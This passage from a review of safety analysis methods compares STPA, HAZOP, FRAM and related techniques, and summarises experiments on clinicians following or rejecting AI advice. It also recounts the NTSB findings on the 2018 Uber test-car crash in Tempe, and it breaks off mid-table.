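The people affected by an image filter may disagree about what it should prevent, whereas everyone on a hospital ward wants patients with sepsis to survive. Suppose users enter 10,000 prompts, 100 of which ask for harmful pictures. A strict filter blocks 95 of the harmful prompts and 990 harmless ones, while a looser filter blocks 80 harmful prompts and 99 harmless ones. The strict filter stops 15 more harmful prompts but also blocks 891 more harmless ones. A company worried about its reputation may accept this tradeoff, but an artist whose ordinary work the filter keeps rejecting may not.

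STPA can link each filter setting to the losses it might cause, but it doesn't determine how many rejected drawings are acceptable to prevent one harmful picture. PHASE makes disagreement about this tradeoff easier to see by having analysts identify stakeholders and their values before they list losses. Somebody still has to decide, and the control diagram can show who currently does, which in the storyboard analysis is usually the product team.

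The choice of losses also affects which mistakes analysts look for. In the welfare study's published table, the losses are wrongful refusal, worsening performance and inability to contest a decision. If the city also counted payments to people who don't qualify as a loss, the analysts would have to consider caseworkers overturning correct refusals. A rule that made refusals easier to overturn would then reduce one loss but might increase another.

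Rismani and colleagues asked artists what they valued, and the answers helped put creativity on the list of losses for the storyboard tool. The studies of the infants' warning system and of Avola report no such discussions with parents or benefits applicants, who might have named losses that the experts did not.

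## Comparisons of methods and tests of the analysts who use them

A hospital choosing a safety analysis method would like to know whether analysts find more of the real dangers with one method than with another, and whether a second team using the same method would produce the same list. Researchers call agreement with the right answer validity, and agreement between teams using the same method reliability. Salmon's *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* describes the lack of evidence on both as a long-standing problem for methods that analyse people and technology together. A few studies have tried to provide this evidence, but hardly any involve a person interpreting an AI's output.

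### Three methods in one intensive care unit

In 2022 the SAM project applied FRAM, SHERPA and SMART's bow-ties to intravenous medication at several levels of automation in one English intensive care unit. The project's guidance page, *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* from the University of York, gives a typical issue for each method.

With FRAM, analysts ask why doctors rarely write a complete prescription when official guidance says they should. Doctors may have good reasons, and the answer may depend on the drug, the time pressure and how experienced the doctor and nurse are. With SHERPA, analysts go through a task step by step and look for errors such as a nurse printing the right label but sticking it on the wrong syringe. The SMART example is an autonomous infusion pump that operates as if it had permission to go outside clinical guidelines when it does not.

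The project team concluded that the three methods complement each other, and the examples support this. A team that only drew bow-ties would have little reason to ask about incomplete prescriptions, and a team that only used SHERPA would not find a network fault that cuts the pump off from the hospital's records. Incomplete prescriptions, the issue identified with FRAM, may also become more serious with automation, because an experienced nurse can often fill a gap in a prescription but a pump may not be able to.

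York also warns that it is impossible to compare methods without confounding. Results depend on who does the analysis. An analyst who tries each method in turn knows more about the system by the end, and experts who join a session may mention a danger that has nothing to do with the method in use. These are real problems for a small project, but "impossible" is too strong, because a study that randomly assigned many analysts to methods would even out most of the differences in talent and luck.

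### What mining engineers thought of four methods

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues asked people from industry to try four methods, including STPA, in three one-day workshops in 2021. Each workshop had eight or nine participants. One covered driverless haul trucks, another an automated longwall (a machine that cuts coal along a wide underground face), and the third a coal processing plant run by remote control.

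HAZID, short for hazard identification, is a guided discussion in which a group lists unwanted events with their causes and consequences and rates the risk. FMECA is a version of FMEA that also ranks how serious each failure would be.

SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience) examines how people decide what to do. The group using it lists what people must monitor to know that the system is safe. It then considers seven ways someone might choose an action, such as following the procedure, copying colleagues, acting out of habit or guessing. For each, the group decides whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate it.

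The four methods led the groups to similar information. In the HAZID session, for example, over-reliance was one of eleven causes of a collision with a haul truck, in which a driver parks too close to the truck's path because they "know" the system will stop it. The SAfER group identified the same behaviour as a habit that the design should prevent. They wanted the design to promote another habit, which drivers of light vehicles develop after a while, of taking corners in a way that keeps them clear of the trucks' projected routes without looking at the screen. The group also wanted to prevent drivers from assuming that a truck will follow the existing wheel tracks, although a driver who has stopped checking the screen could easily start to assume this.

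After the workshops, participants rated each method from 1 to 5. The overall score combines their answers about finding threats, judging the size of the impact and deciding what to do.

| Method | Overall effectiveness | Finding threats | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 4.00 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.71 | 3.63 |

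The differences in ratings are tiny. SAfER and STPA each received 24 answers on effectiveness, and they would have tied if three of SAfER's had been one step lower. Hassall and colleagues have no surveys from after the haul-truck workshop, so each question has seven to nine respondents. They also write in their abstract that participants rated SAfER best for judging impacts, but in their results HAZID scored highest on that question (3.89), and SAfER and STPA tied for last (3.50).

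The ratings also don't show which method exposed the most danger, because participants can say whether a session felt productive but don't know what they overlooked. Many of the analyses were unfinished. None of the workshops completed a SAfER analysis, and the haul-truck group got through only four of the seven kinds of strategy. That group's STPA worksheet covers four control actions, two of which concern filling a tanker and look like examples left over from the training.

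Every workshop gave each method about 75 minutes, beginning with HAZID and ending with STPA. Because the order never changed, nobody can separate its effects from those of the methods. By mid-afternoon the participants may have been tired, which would put STPA at a disadvantage. But they had also spent most of a day discussing the same system, which would help them draw its control diagram.

The comments are more informative than the scores. Several participants liked STPA's diagram, and one said drawing it was a good way to get the team to agree on how the system worked. Another pointed out that doing an STPA requires knowing the control systems. Participants found HAZID familiar but subjective and dependent on past experience, which is a handicap with new technology. Some thought SAfER was a good design tool but not really a risk assessment.

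Hassall and colleagues suggest a hybrid that starts with STPA's diagram, continues with HAZID for existing systems or a modified FMECA for new ones, and adds a revised SAfER. They have not yet tried it.

### HAZOP against STPA

Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, compared HAZOP and STPA. Large ports keep automated machines away from people, but small ports can't afford a separate terminal. In the system they studied, driverless carriers would therefore share the roads with lorries, manually driven machines, and workers on foot or on bicycles.

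Two researchers carried out a HAZOP and three others carried out an STPA. Both teams used the same description of the system. The two analyses took about the same time and produced mostly similar scenarios. Both teams did well at finding commands that came late or in the wrong order, which is unsurprising because HAZOP's guide words and STPA's types of unsafe control action overlap heavily.

The differences came from the theories behind the methods. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from what the designers intended, so it assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. An STPA team can also consider a system that works as designed and still causes harm, such as the retrained sepsis model. It asks what feedback shows that a command has taken effect, which a HAZOP team may overlook.

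However, STPA required everyone in the team to understand its vocabulary and the basics of feedback control, while only the leader of a HAZOP needs to know that method well. The STPA team also found that the amount of text sometimes hindered group work. The need for training would matter on a hospital ward, where a nurse can discuss "the alert arrives late" without any training but may say little in a meeting about control structures and loss scenarios. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* also describes HAZOP as easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA, partly because of how analysts break the system down into its functions.

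The port study had only five researchers, all from one Finnish institute, and they compared their experiences instead of counting hazards. The people in the system are mostly other traffic, so the study provides little evidence of how well either method handles someone who has to interpret advice.

Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that, in comparisons with older methods, analysts using STPA found every causal scenario the others found, and many more, at much lower cost. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim. Their own two analyses took similar amounts of time.

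*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a study in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, in which analysts work back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. The students identified software safety requirements more effectively with STPA but took longer. They were beginners and looked only for software requirements, so the results may not apply to experienced analysts or to problems such as a doctor misreading an AI's score.

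After seminars and workshops on STPA, NRC staff tried the method and found real flaws in instrumentation and control designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is good evidence that STPA can find flaws that a finished analysis missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA is the superior method, because a second team may find new flaws with any method. A stronger test would also have a HAZOP team re-examine designs that an STPA team had already analyzed.

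In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun and Li (2021) chose automatic emergency braking that also warns the driver, a system closer to the sepsis alert. But they judged the methods with a model of why people accept new technology. Like the mining survey, their comparison helps predict which method engineers will adopt, but it doesn't show which one exposes more of the ways a driver could misunderstand a warning.

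### Scoring an analysis

Some researchers use a technique called signal detection to score analysts against a benchmark. Suppose experts list 50 possible hazards for the sepsis alert and judge 20 of them to be real. Two teams then analyse the alert without seeing the list. Each real hazard counts as a hit if a team reports it and a miss if the team leaves it out. Each of the other 30 counts as a false alarm if reported and a correct rejection if left out.

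| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 16 | 30 |
| Hits (H) | 12 | 15 |
| Misses (M) | 8 | 5 |
| False alarms (FA) | 4 | 15 |
| Correct rejections (CR) | 26 | 15 |
| Hit rate, H / (H + M) | 60% | 75% |
| False alarm rate, FA / (FA + CR) | 13% | 50% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The Matthews correlation combines all four counts:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

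The correlation is 1 for a perfect match with the experts and 0 for no relationship. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. Team B lists nearly twice as many hazards and has more hits, but its correlation is much lower.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. In EAST-BL, analysts map the links between tasks, people and information and ask what would happen if a link broke. In Net-HARMS, they look for risks in each task and for new risks that arise when those risks interact. Groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions, so the researchers could compare each person's analyses with each other and with a benchmark.

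The participants using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant difference between them. The methods may still differ, because a small study can miss a real difference. The results suggest that a hospital shouldn't treat one person's STPA as a stable result, since the same analyst might produce a noticeably different list a few weeks later.

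McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods, including STPA and FRAM, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. STPA had the highest hit rate and the highest correlation with the benchmark. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA's results could equally be due to its analyst being the best of the four.

### A test on an automated vehicle

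*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* comes closest to testing analysts on an AI system. Its 30 participants, who worked in safety or human factors, analysed the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona and repeated the exercise four weeks later. They used three methods for explaining past accidents, one of which, CAST, uses the same control diagrams as STPA.

The researchers gave participants the contributing factors in advance, so with CAST they only had to attach each factor to the right control or feedback link and classify the type of failure. Even so, the average hit rate between a person's first and second attempts was 66% for placing the factors and 43% for classifying them. An analyst looking for hazards in a new system also has to identify the factors.

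Analysts agreed more when they used CAST, with a typical hit rate of 57% compared with 42% for each of the other methods. Part of this advantage may come from the materials, since participants had 17 factors to place with CAST but 37 and 35 with the others, and they received a finished control diagram. In a real STPA, analysts draw the diagram themselves and may disagree about whether to include the model's developers.

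The study also describes earlier healthcare work by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams used the same method, AcciMap, to map the causes of an incident and drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links. The teams were more consistent about people and processes close to the event than about the organisation above them. If hazard analysts behave the same way, two teams studying the sepsis alert would probably agree that a doctor might ignore a score, but differ over whether to include retraining in the analysis.

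### Pooling several analysts

Weak results from individuals may matter less if a hospital combines several analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but validity rose significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' results.

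Pooling can also accumulate mistakes, as *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns. Suppose five analysts work independently, and each has a 40% chance of reporting any given real hazard and a 10% chance of reporting any given false one. The chance that at least one of them reports a real hazard is 92%:

1 − 0.60⁵ = 0.92

For a false hazard, it is 41%:

1 − 0.90⁵ = 0.41

If the hospital keeps only the hazards that at least two analysts reported, the share of false ones falls to 8%, but the share of real ones also falls, to 66%. This would discard anything that only one person could have known, such as a night nurse's habit of entering measurements late. It would be safer to keep every item and have people who know the ward review the list. Using several analysts also helps less if they think alike. For example, five engineers who all stop their analysis at the edge of the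 software will all miss the doctor's misunderstanding.

Dallat and colleagues found another reason to keep unusual items. Subject experts reviewed the participants' false alarms and judged that some might be credible risks. The benchmark, which two of the three researchers had written and experts had reviewed, was evidently incomplete.

An incomplete benchmark can reverse a ranking. In the sepsis example, suppose five of team B's false alarms turn out to be real hazards that the experts had overlooked, and team A had reported none of them. Team B's correlation then rises from 0.25 to 0.41, while team A's falls from 0.49 to 0.34. This is most likely with new technology, because nobody yet has enough experience to write a complete benchmark.

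The count of correct rejections is also partly arbitrary. If the experts added 50 far-fetched hazards that neither team would report, team B's original score would double to 0.49 without any change in its analysis.

### What a fair trial would measure

A longer list of findings can reflect how finely a team divides them. One team might write a single entry, "doctor misreads the score", while another writes separate entries for the day shift, the night shift and the weekend. A list also grows with the time spent on it and the number of prompts. Fifty entries about late alerts may also be less useful to a hospital than one about retraining.

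Even a count of real hazards leaves out their severity. Team B found three more real hazards than team A but also raised 11 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes an hour to dismiss and one of the three extra hazards could kill a patient, team B's analysis was more useful despite its lower correlation.

A fair trial on the sepsis alert would assign teams to methods at random and give every team the same documents, time and access to ward staff. Some teams should use no formal method, so that the trial can show whether any method beats an ordinary discussion. The organisers would need to train participants well enough that the results did not mainly reflect who had used HAZOP before.

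The benchmark should be based on actual incidents as well as opinions. The organisers could choose a system that has been in use for several years, give the teams only what its designers knew at the start, and check the results against later incidents. Assessors who did not know which method each team had used would merge duplicates and judge any new hazards on their merits. They would report separately on decisions, misinterpretation, feedback during use and feedback over time, since a method could do well on one and badly on another. They would also record how many hours each team spent and how closely teams using the same method agreed.

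Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many teams. Suppose half of the STPA teams and a fifth of the HAZOP teams found the retraining problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 40 teams for each method, or 320 people in total if each team had four people.

A hospital can do something much cheaper with two teams that work separately. If one team finds 20 real hazards, the other finds 15, and six appear on both lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of the total:

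20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together, the teams have found 29 different hazards, so about 21 remain to be found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones.

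## Experiments on people using AI: do the modelled hazards occur?

Even a complete list of hazards would not show how often each one happens. Doctors might follow a wrong score one time in fifty or four times in five, and the two rates call for very different safeguards. Experiments that give professionals wrong advice can narrow the range.

Experiments that test whether the modelled hazards occur are a small part of the research. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025. Benefits such as greater accuracy, faster work or user acceptance were reported in 121 of them, but most measured short-term performance on a task, and only 31 raised concerns about patient safety. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked people to rate their own, which is a poor guide to what a doctor will do when an AI's score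 is wrong. Only six measured whether people's trust matched the AI's performance. Bach and colleagues found a similar preference for subjective ratings across safety-critical industries.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3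 to 19.7).

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The 14 points are therefore an average that includes three cases with good advice and some doctors who never looked at the advice. If the errors did damage only in the flawed cases, and only to doctors who consulted ChatGPT, the loss in those cases was about 40 points:

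14 × 2 / 0.70 = 40

This rough figure is closer to what a hazard analysis needs, because the analyst wants to know what happens after a doctor reads wrong advice. But it overstates the harm from having the AI, because the comparison group received correct advice and some of the difference may reflect help that the other doctors didn't get. A third group with no AI would have shown how many of the mistakes doctors would have made anyway. The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the 20 hours of training may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

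An older experiment found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped, but an analyst could not assume that a senior doctor would catch the AI's errors.

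Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes an AI makes by itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by using GPT-4's own mistakes. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

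The table compares how often doctors followed wrong advice in this experiment and in the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues.

| Experiment | Form of the wrong advice | How often doctors followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme drug doses, planted by the researchers | 17% (did not stop it) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Single diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
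| Spitzer and colleagues | Ranked list of five diagnoses | 63% to 80% |

Over-reliance clearly occurs, but its rate depends heavily on the task and the display. The intensive-care doctors had the lowest rate, probably because the AI's doses were extreme and the doctors had already chosen their own. The radiologists' figures count every wrong diagnosis that matched GPT-4's, including some that the radiologists would have made unaided. The groups of radiologists also saw different wrong diagnoses, because GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in seven when it produced a list.

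Colleagues can add to the pressure to follow an AI. In the intensive-care simulation, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade each doctor to accept an unsafe dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, first decided to stop the dose but then let it go ahead. Two people are too few to give a reliable rate, but an analyst who includes only the doctor and the screen in a diagram would leave out this hazard.

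### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance also occurs. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected 6% to 9% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, depending on whether the reasoning was sound, and followed 30% of its wrong ones. Because GPT-4 was right far more often than it was wrong, the two kinds of mistake would affect patients about equally often. In 100 cases with the same 80% accuracy, radiologists would follow about six of the 20 wrong diagnoses and reject between five and seven of the 80 correct ones. Every group of radiologists also did worse than GPT-4 alone.

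People can lose a large benefit by ignoring good advice. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, summarises an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 doctors and nurses looked for signs of moisture damage in wounds. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, which would raise the accuracy of someone who is right half the time alone to about 91%. Wrong advice made the participants less accurate.

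Strong and colleagues also describe studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing within expected bounds. This is a particular danger for the sepsis alert, because most of its alerts would be false even if the model worked as its developers promised. A hospital that responds to over-reliance by telling staff to be more sceptical could leave more patients untreated.

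### Do explanations help?

Designers often propose explanations as the remedy for both problems. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty were a prominent feature. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy. In 22, some formats added to people's mental workload or led them to rely too much on the AI. The two counts total 60, so at least seven studies found both benefits and drawbacks. The counts don't measure how large the effects were, and the reviewers did not formally assess the quality of the studies.

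The radiology experiment shows how much the format of the AI's advice can matter. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 19.2. A single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but both differences could be due to chance. The list had the smallest estimated gain, although a designer might have expected it to be the safest format because doctors normally consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can make a list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

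Asking the radiologists which format they preferred would not have exposed the problem, since they rated all three about equally helpful.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to doctors' ability to check it, but their results only partly support this. When GPT-4 reached a correct diagnosis by faulty reasoning, radiologists accepted it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps closely, faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful. Some of the benefit may come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

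Another common remedy is to have doctors commit to a judgment before they see the AI's, as the intensive-care doctors did. That study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much the order helped. Committing first might protect patients from the model's mistakes but also lose much of the benefit of its correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The intensive-care doctors did remain open to advice, changing at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the recommendation.

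### "The interface shall show confidence"

Hazard analyses often lead to requirements such as displaying a confidence score, which the diagnosis interface by Hagiwara and colleagues includes. An inspector can check this requirement by looking at the screen, but whether the score protects patients depends on how high the score is when the model is wrong and how staff respond to it.

Suppose the sepsis model produces 100 wrong outputs and staff follow 60 of them. The hospital then adds a confidence level. Staff now follow only 30% of the wrong outputs that carry low confidence, but the display reassures them about the rest, and they follow 80% of those. If half of the wrong outputs carry low confidence, staff follow 55 in total:

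50 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.80 = 55

If only 20 of them do, staff follow 70, which is more than before the change:

20 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.80 = 70

With these numbers, the display helps only if the model has low confidence in more than 40% of its mistakes. A better requirement would set a minimum for that share. In a test, staff who see the display would also have to follow fewer wrong outputs than staff who don't, without rejecting more correct ones.

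Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a related display. In a randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

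The result is encouraging, but the true effect could be small, and the trial cannot show how much of it came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic light. The source of the rating may also have mattered, because it was an average from three language models of different families and so did not depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. Other models may also find it easier to spot an error that researchers inserted than one they would make themselves.

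A similar second opinion on the ward would have to come from a model that does not rely on the same out-of-date measurements as the sepsis model. A confidence display would not help the doctor who mistakes 18% for the risk without treatment, because the model's confidence in that number could be justified.

### Skill and judgement over months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. The best evidence on longer use comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use such a system for some of their patients. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before they began using the system to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational,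 so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial was prospective but not randomised. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

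| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before, but this doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

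The two studies also tested different situations. The doctors in Poland performed some colonoscopies without AI while still using it for others, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors no longer have the AI. A hospital whose network fails one night is closer to the Polish situation, because its nurses would have been using the alert until that day.

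Learning with AI could even build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with computer-aided detection had better results in their later colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Strong and colleagues found few studies of skill loss and no systematic evaluation of it in prospective studies. They treat it as a research gap, not an established effect. Their search ended before the Norwegian trial appeared.

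AI can also shift people's judgement without any loss of skill. In experiments by Glickman and Sharot, members of the public judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. An algorithm that learned from slightly biased judgements amplified the bias, and people who then saw its answers became more biased. A similar shift in doctors' judgement could add to the upward drift in scores that retraining on their notes can cause, though judging faces is very different from diagnosing sepsis.

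The evidence on retraining comes mostly from mathematical analysis, such as Liley and colleagues' work, and from simulation. Vaid and colleagues simulated hospitals that used and retrained models for predicting death and kidney injury in intensive care. The models performed worse after retraining on records that their use had changed. Such simulations must assume how staff respond to a prediction. Experiments on reliance could supply those assumptions if they covered the staff and the kind of output being simulated.

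### Taking a laboratory rate to the ward

Tajima shows how to derive a safety target from a measured reliance rate. In the basic model, the error rate is the probability that a clinician relies on the AI multiplied by the probability that the AI is wrong. Assuming novice nurses rely on the AI about 94% of the time on complex tasks, it must be at least 89% accurate to keep the error rate below 10%.

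That assumption did not come from nurses. Tajima estimated how reliance changes with accuracy from experiments in which 3,502 members of the public predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The effects of experience and complexity are Tajima's own assumptions, guided by earlier research. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative, and they should not go into a safety case as they stand. If clinicians followed only 30% of wrong advice, as the radiologists did with step-by-step reasoning, an accuracy of 67% would meet the same target:

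1 − 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.67

At the 80% that the ranked list reached, the AI would need to be 88% accurate.

The basic model also leaves out correct advice that people reject. Tajima's fuller version adds the mistakes that clinicians make when they override the AI, but it uses the same reliance rate for right and wrong advice. The radiologists' rates were very different, so a hospital needs to measure both. The proposed safety claim for the sepsis alert allowed the model to miss 30% of cases, provided that staff caught 80% of those, for a joint miss rate of 6%. If staff also dismiss 8% of correct alerts, roughly the radiologists' rate for correct diagnoses, the total nearly doubles:

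0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.116

Any of these borrowed rates could be too low or too high for the ward, and none of the experiments tested the silent screen. In the trials with planted errors, the doctors who were given bad advice received it in half of their cases. Where an AI is usually right, staff may check less carefully, so they could miss a larger share of its mistakes. Tired nurses with eight patients also have less time to think than doctors in a study. But a real patient offers more clues than a written case, and a colleague may step in.

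*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in routine care, found little sign of over-reliance. It compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's report on the patient with notes from doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if its conclusions usually matched their own. An average over many patients could also hide a few cases in which a doctor copied a serious mistake.

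The laboratory results still show that over-reliance and under-reliance are plausible, and they give an analyst a range of rates to try in the calculation. If the alert is acceptable when staff follow 20% of its wrong outputs but not when they follow 60%, the hospital must measure this rate among its own staff before it relies on them as a safeguard. Until then, the safety case should record the laboratory rate as an assumption, along with the experiment it came from and the date by which the hospital will replace it.

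## Evidence from practice: accident reports, project reviews and interviews

Experimenters usually watch people use an AI for an hour or two. Accident investigators can sometimes find out how people behaved after months in the job, when they thought nobody was watching. Investigators can also compare what a company expected of its staff with what the staff did.

### The operator in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash second by second. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's driving system was controlling the car while an operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road,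 keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The company assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard in time.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Still looking down |
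| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and starts a one-second pause, without an alert | Still looking down |
| 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Begins to steer |

Some accounts say that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 1.2 seconds, but the NTSB found that it never did.

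Uber's engineers had added the pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to act during the pause, but the car didn't signal to her that it had begun. Even an immediate alert would have come too late for her to stop, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking and the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to notice, unaided, what its software had missed. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

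This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. A car at 45 mph travels more than 500 metres in that time. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially one that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

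Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even with these few checks, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It therefore had evidence that operators were sometimes less attentive than it assumed. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

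The company had removed other safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator and recorded unusual events. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet for recording them and gave the task to the operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

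The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter their complacency. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite lacking experience in safety management. The NTSB also listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

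### Where the methods would have put her

An STPA team would have drawn the operator as a controller who could steer, brake or switch the system off. Her feedback came from the road, the tablet and the alert. The team would have placed the supervisors above her, with feedback that included the cabin video. A SHARD team would have applied its guide words to the flows of information between the car and these people.

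| What happened | In a control structure | In a deviation table |
|---|---|---|
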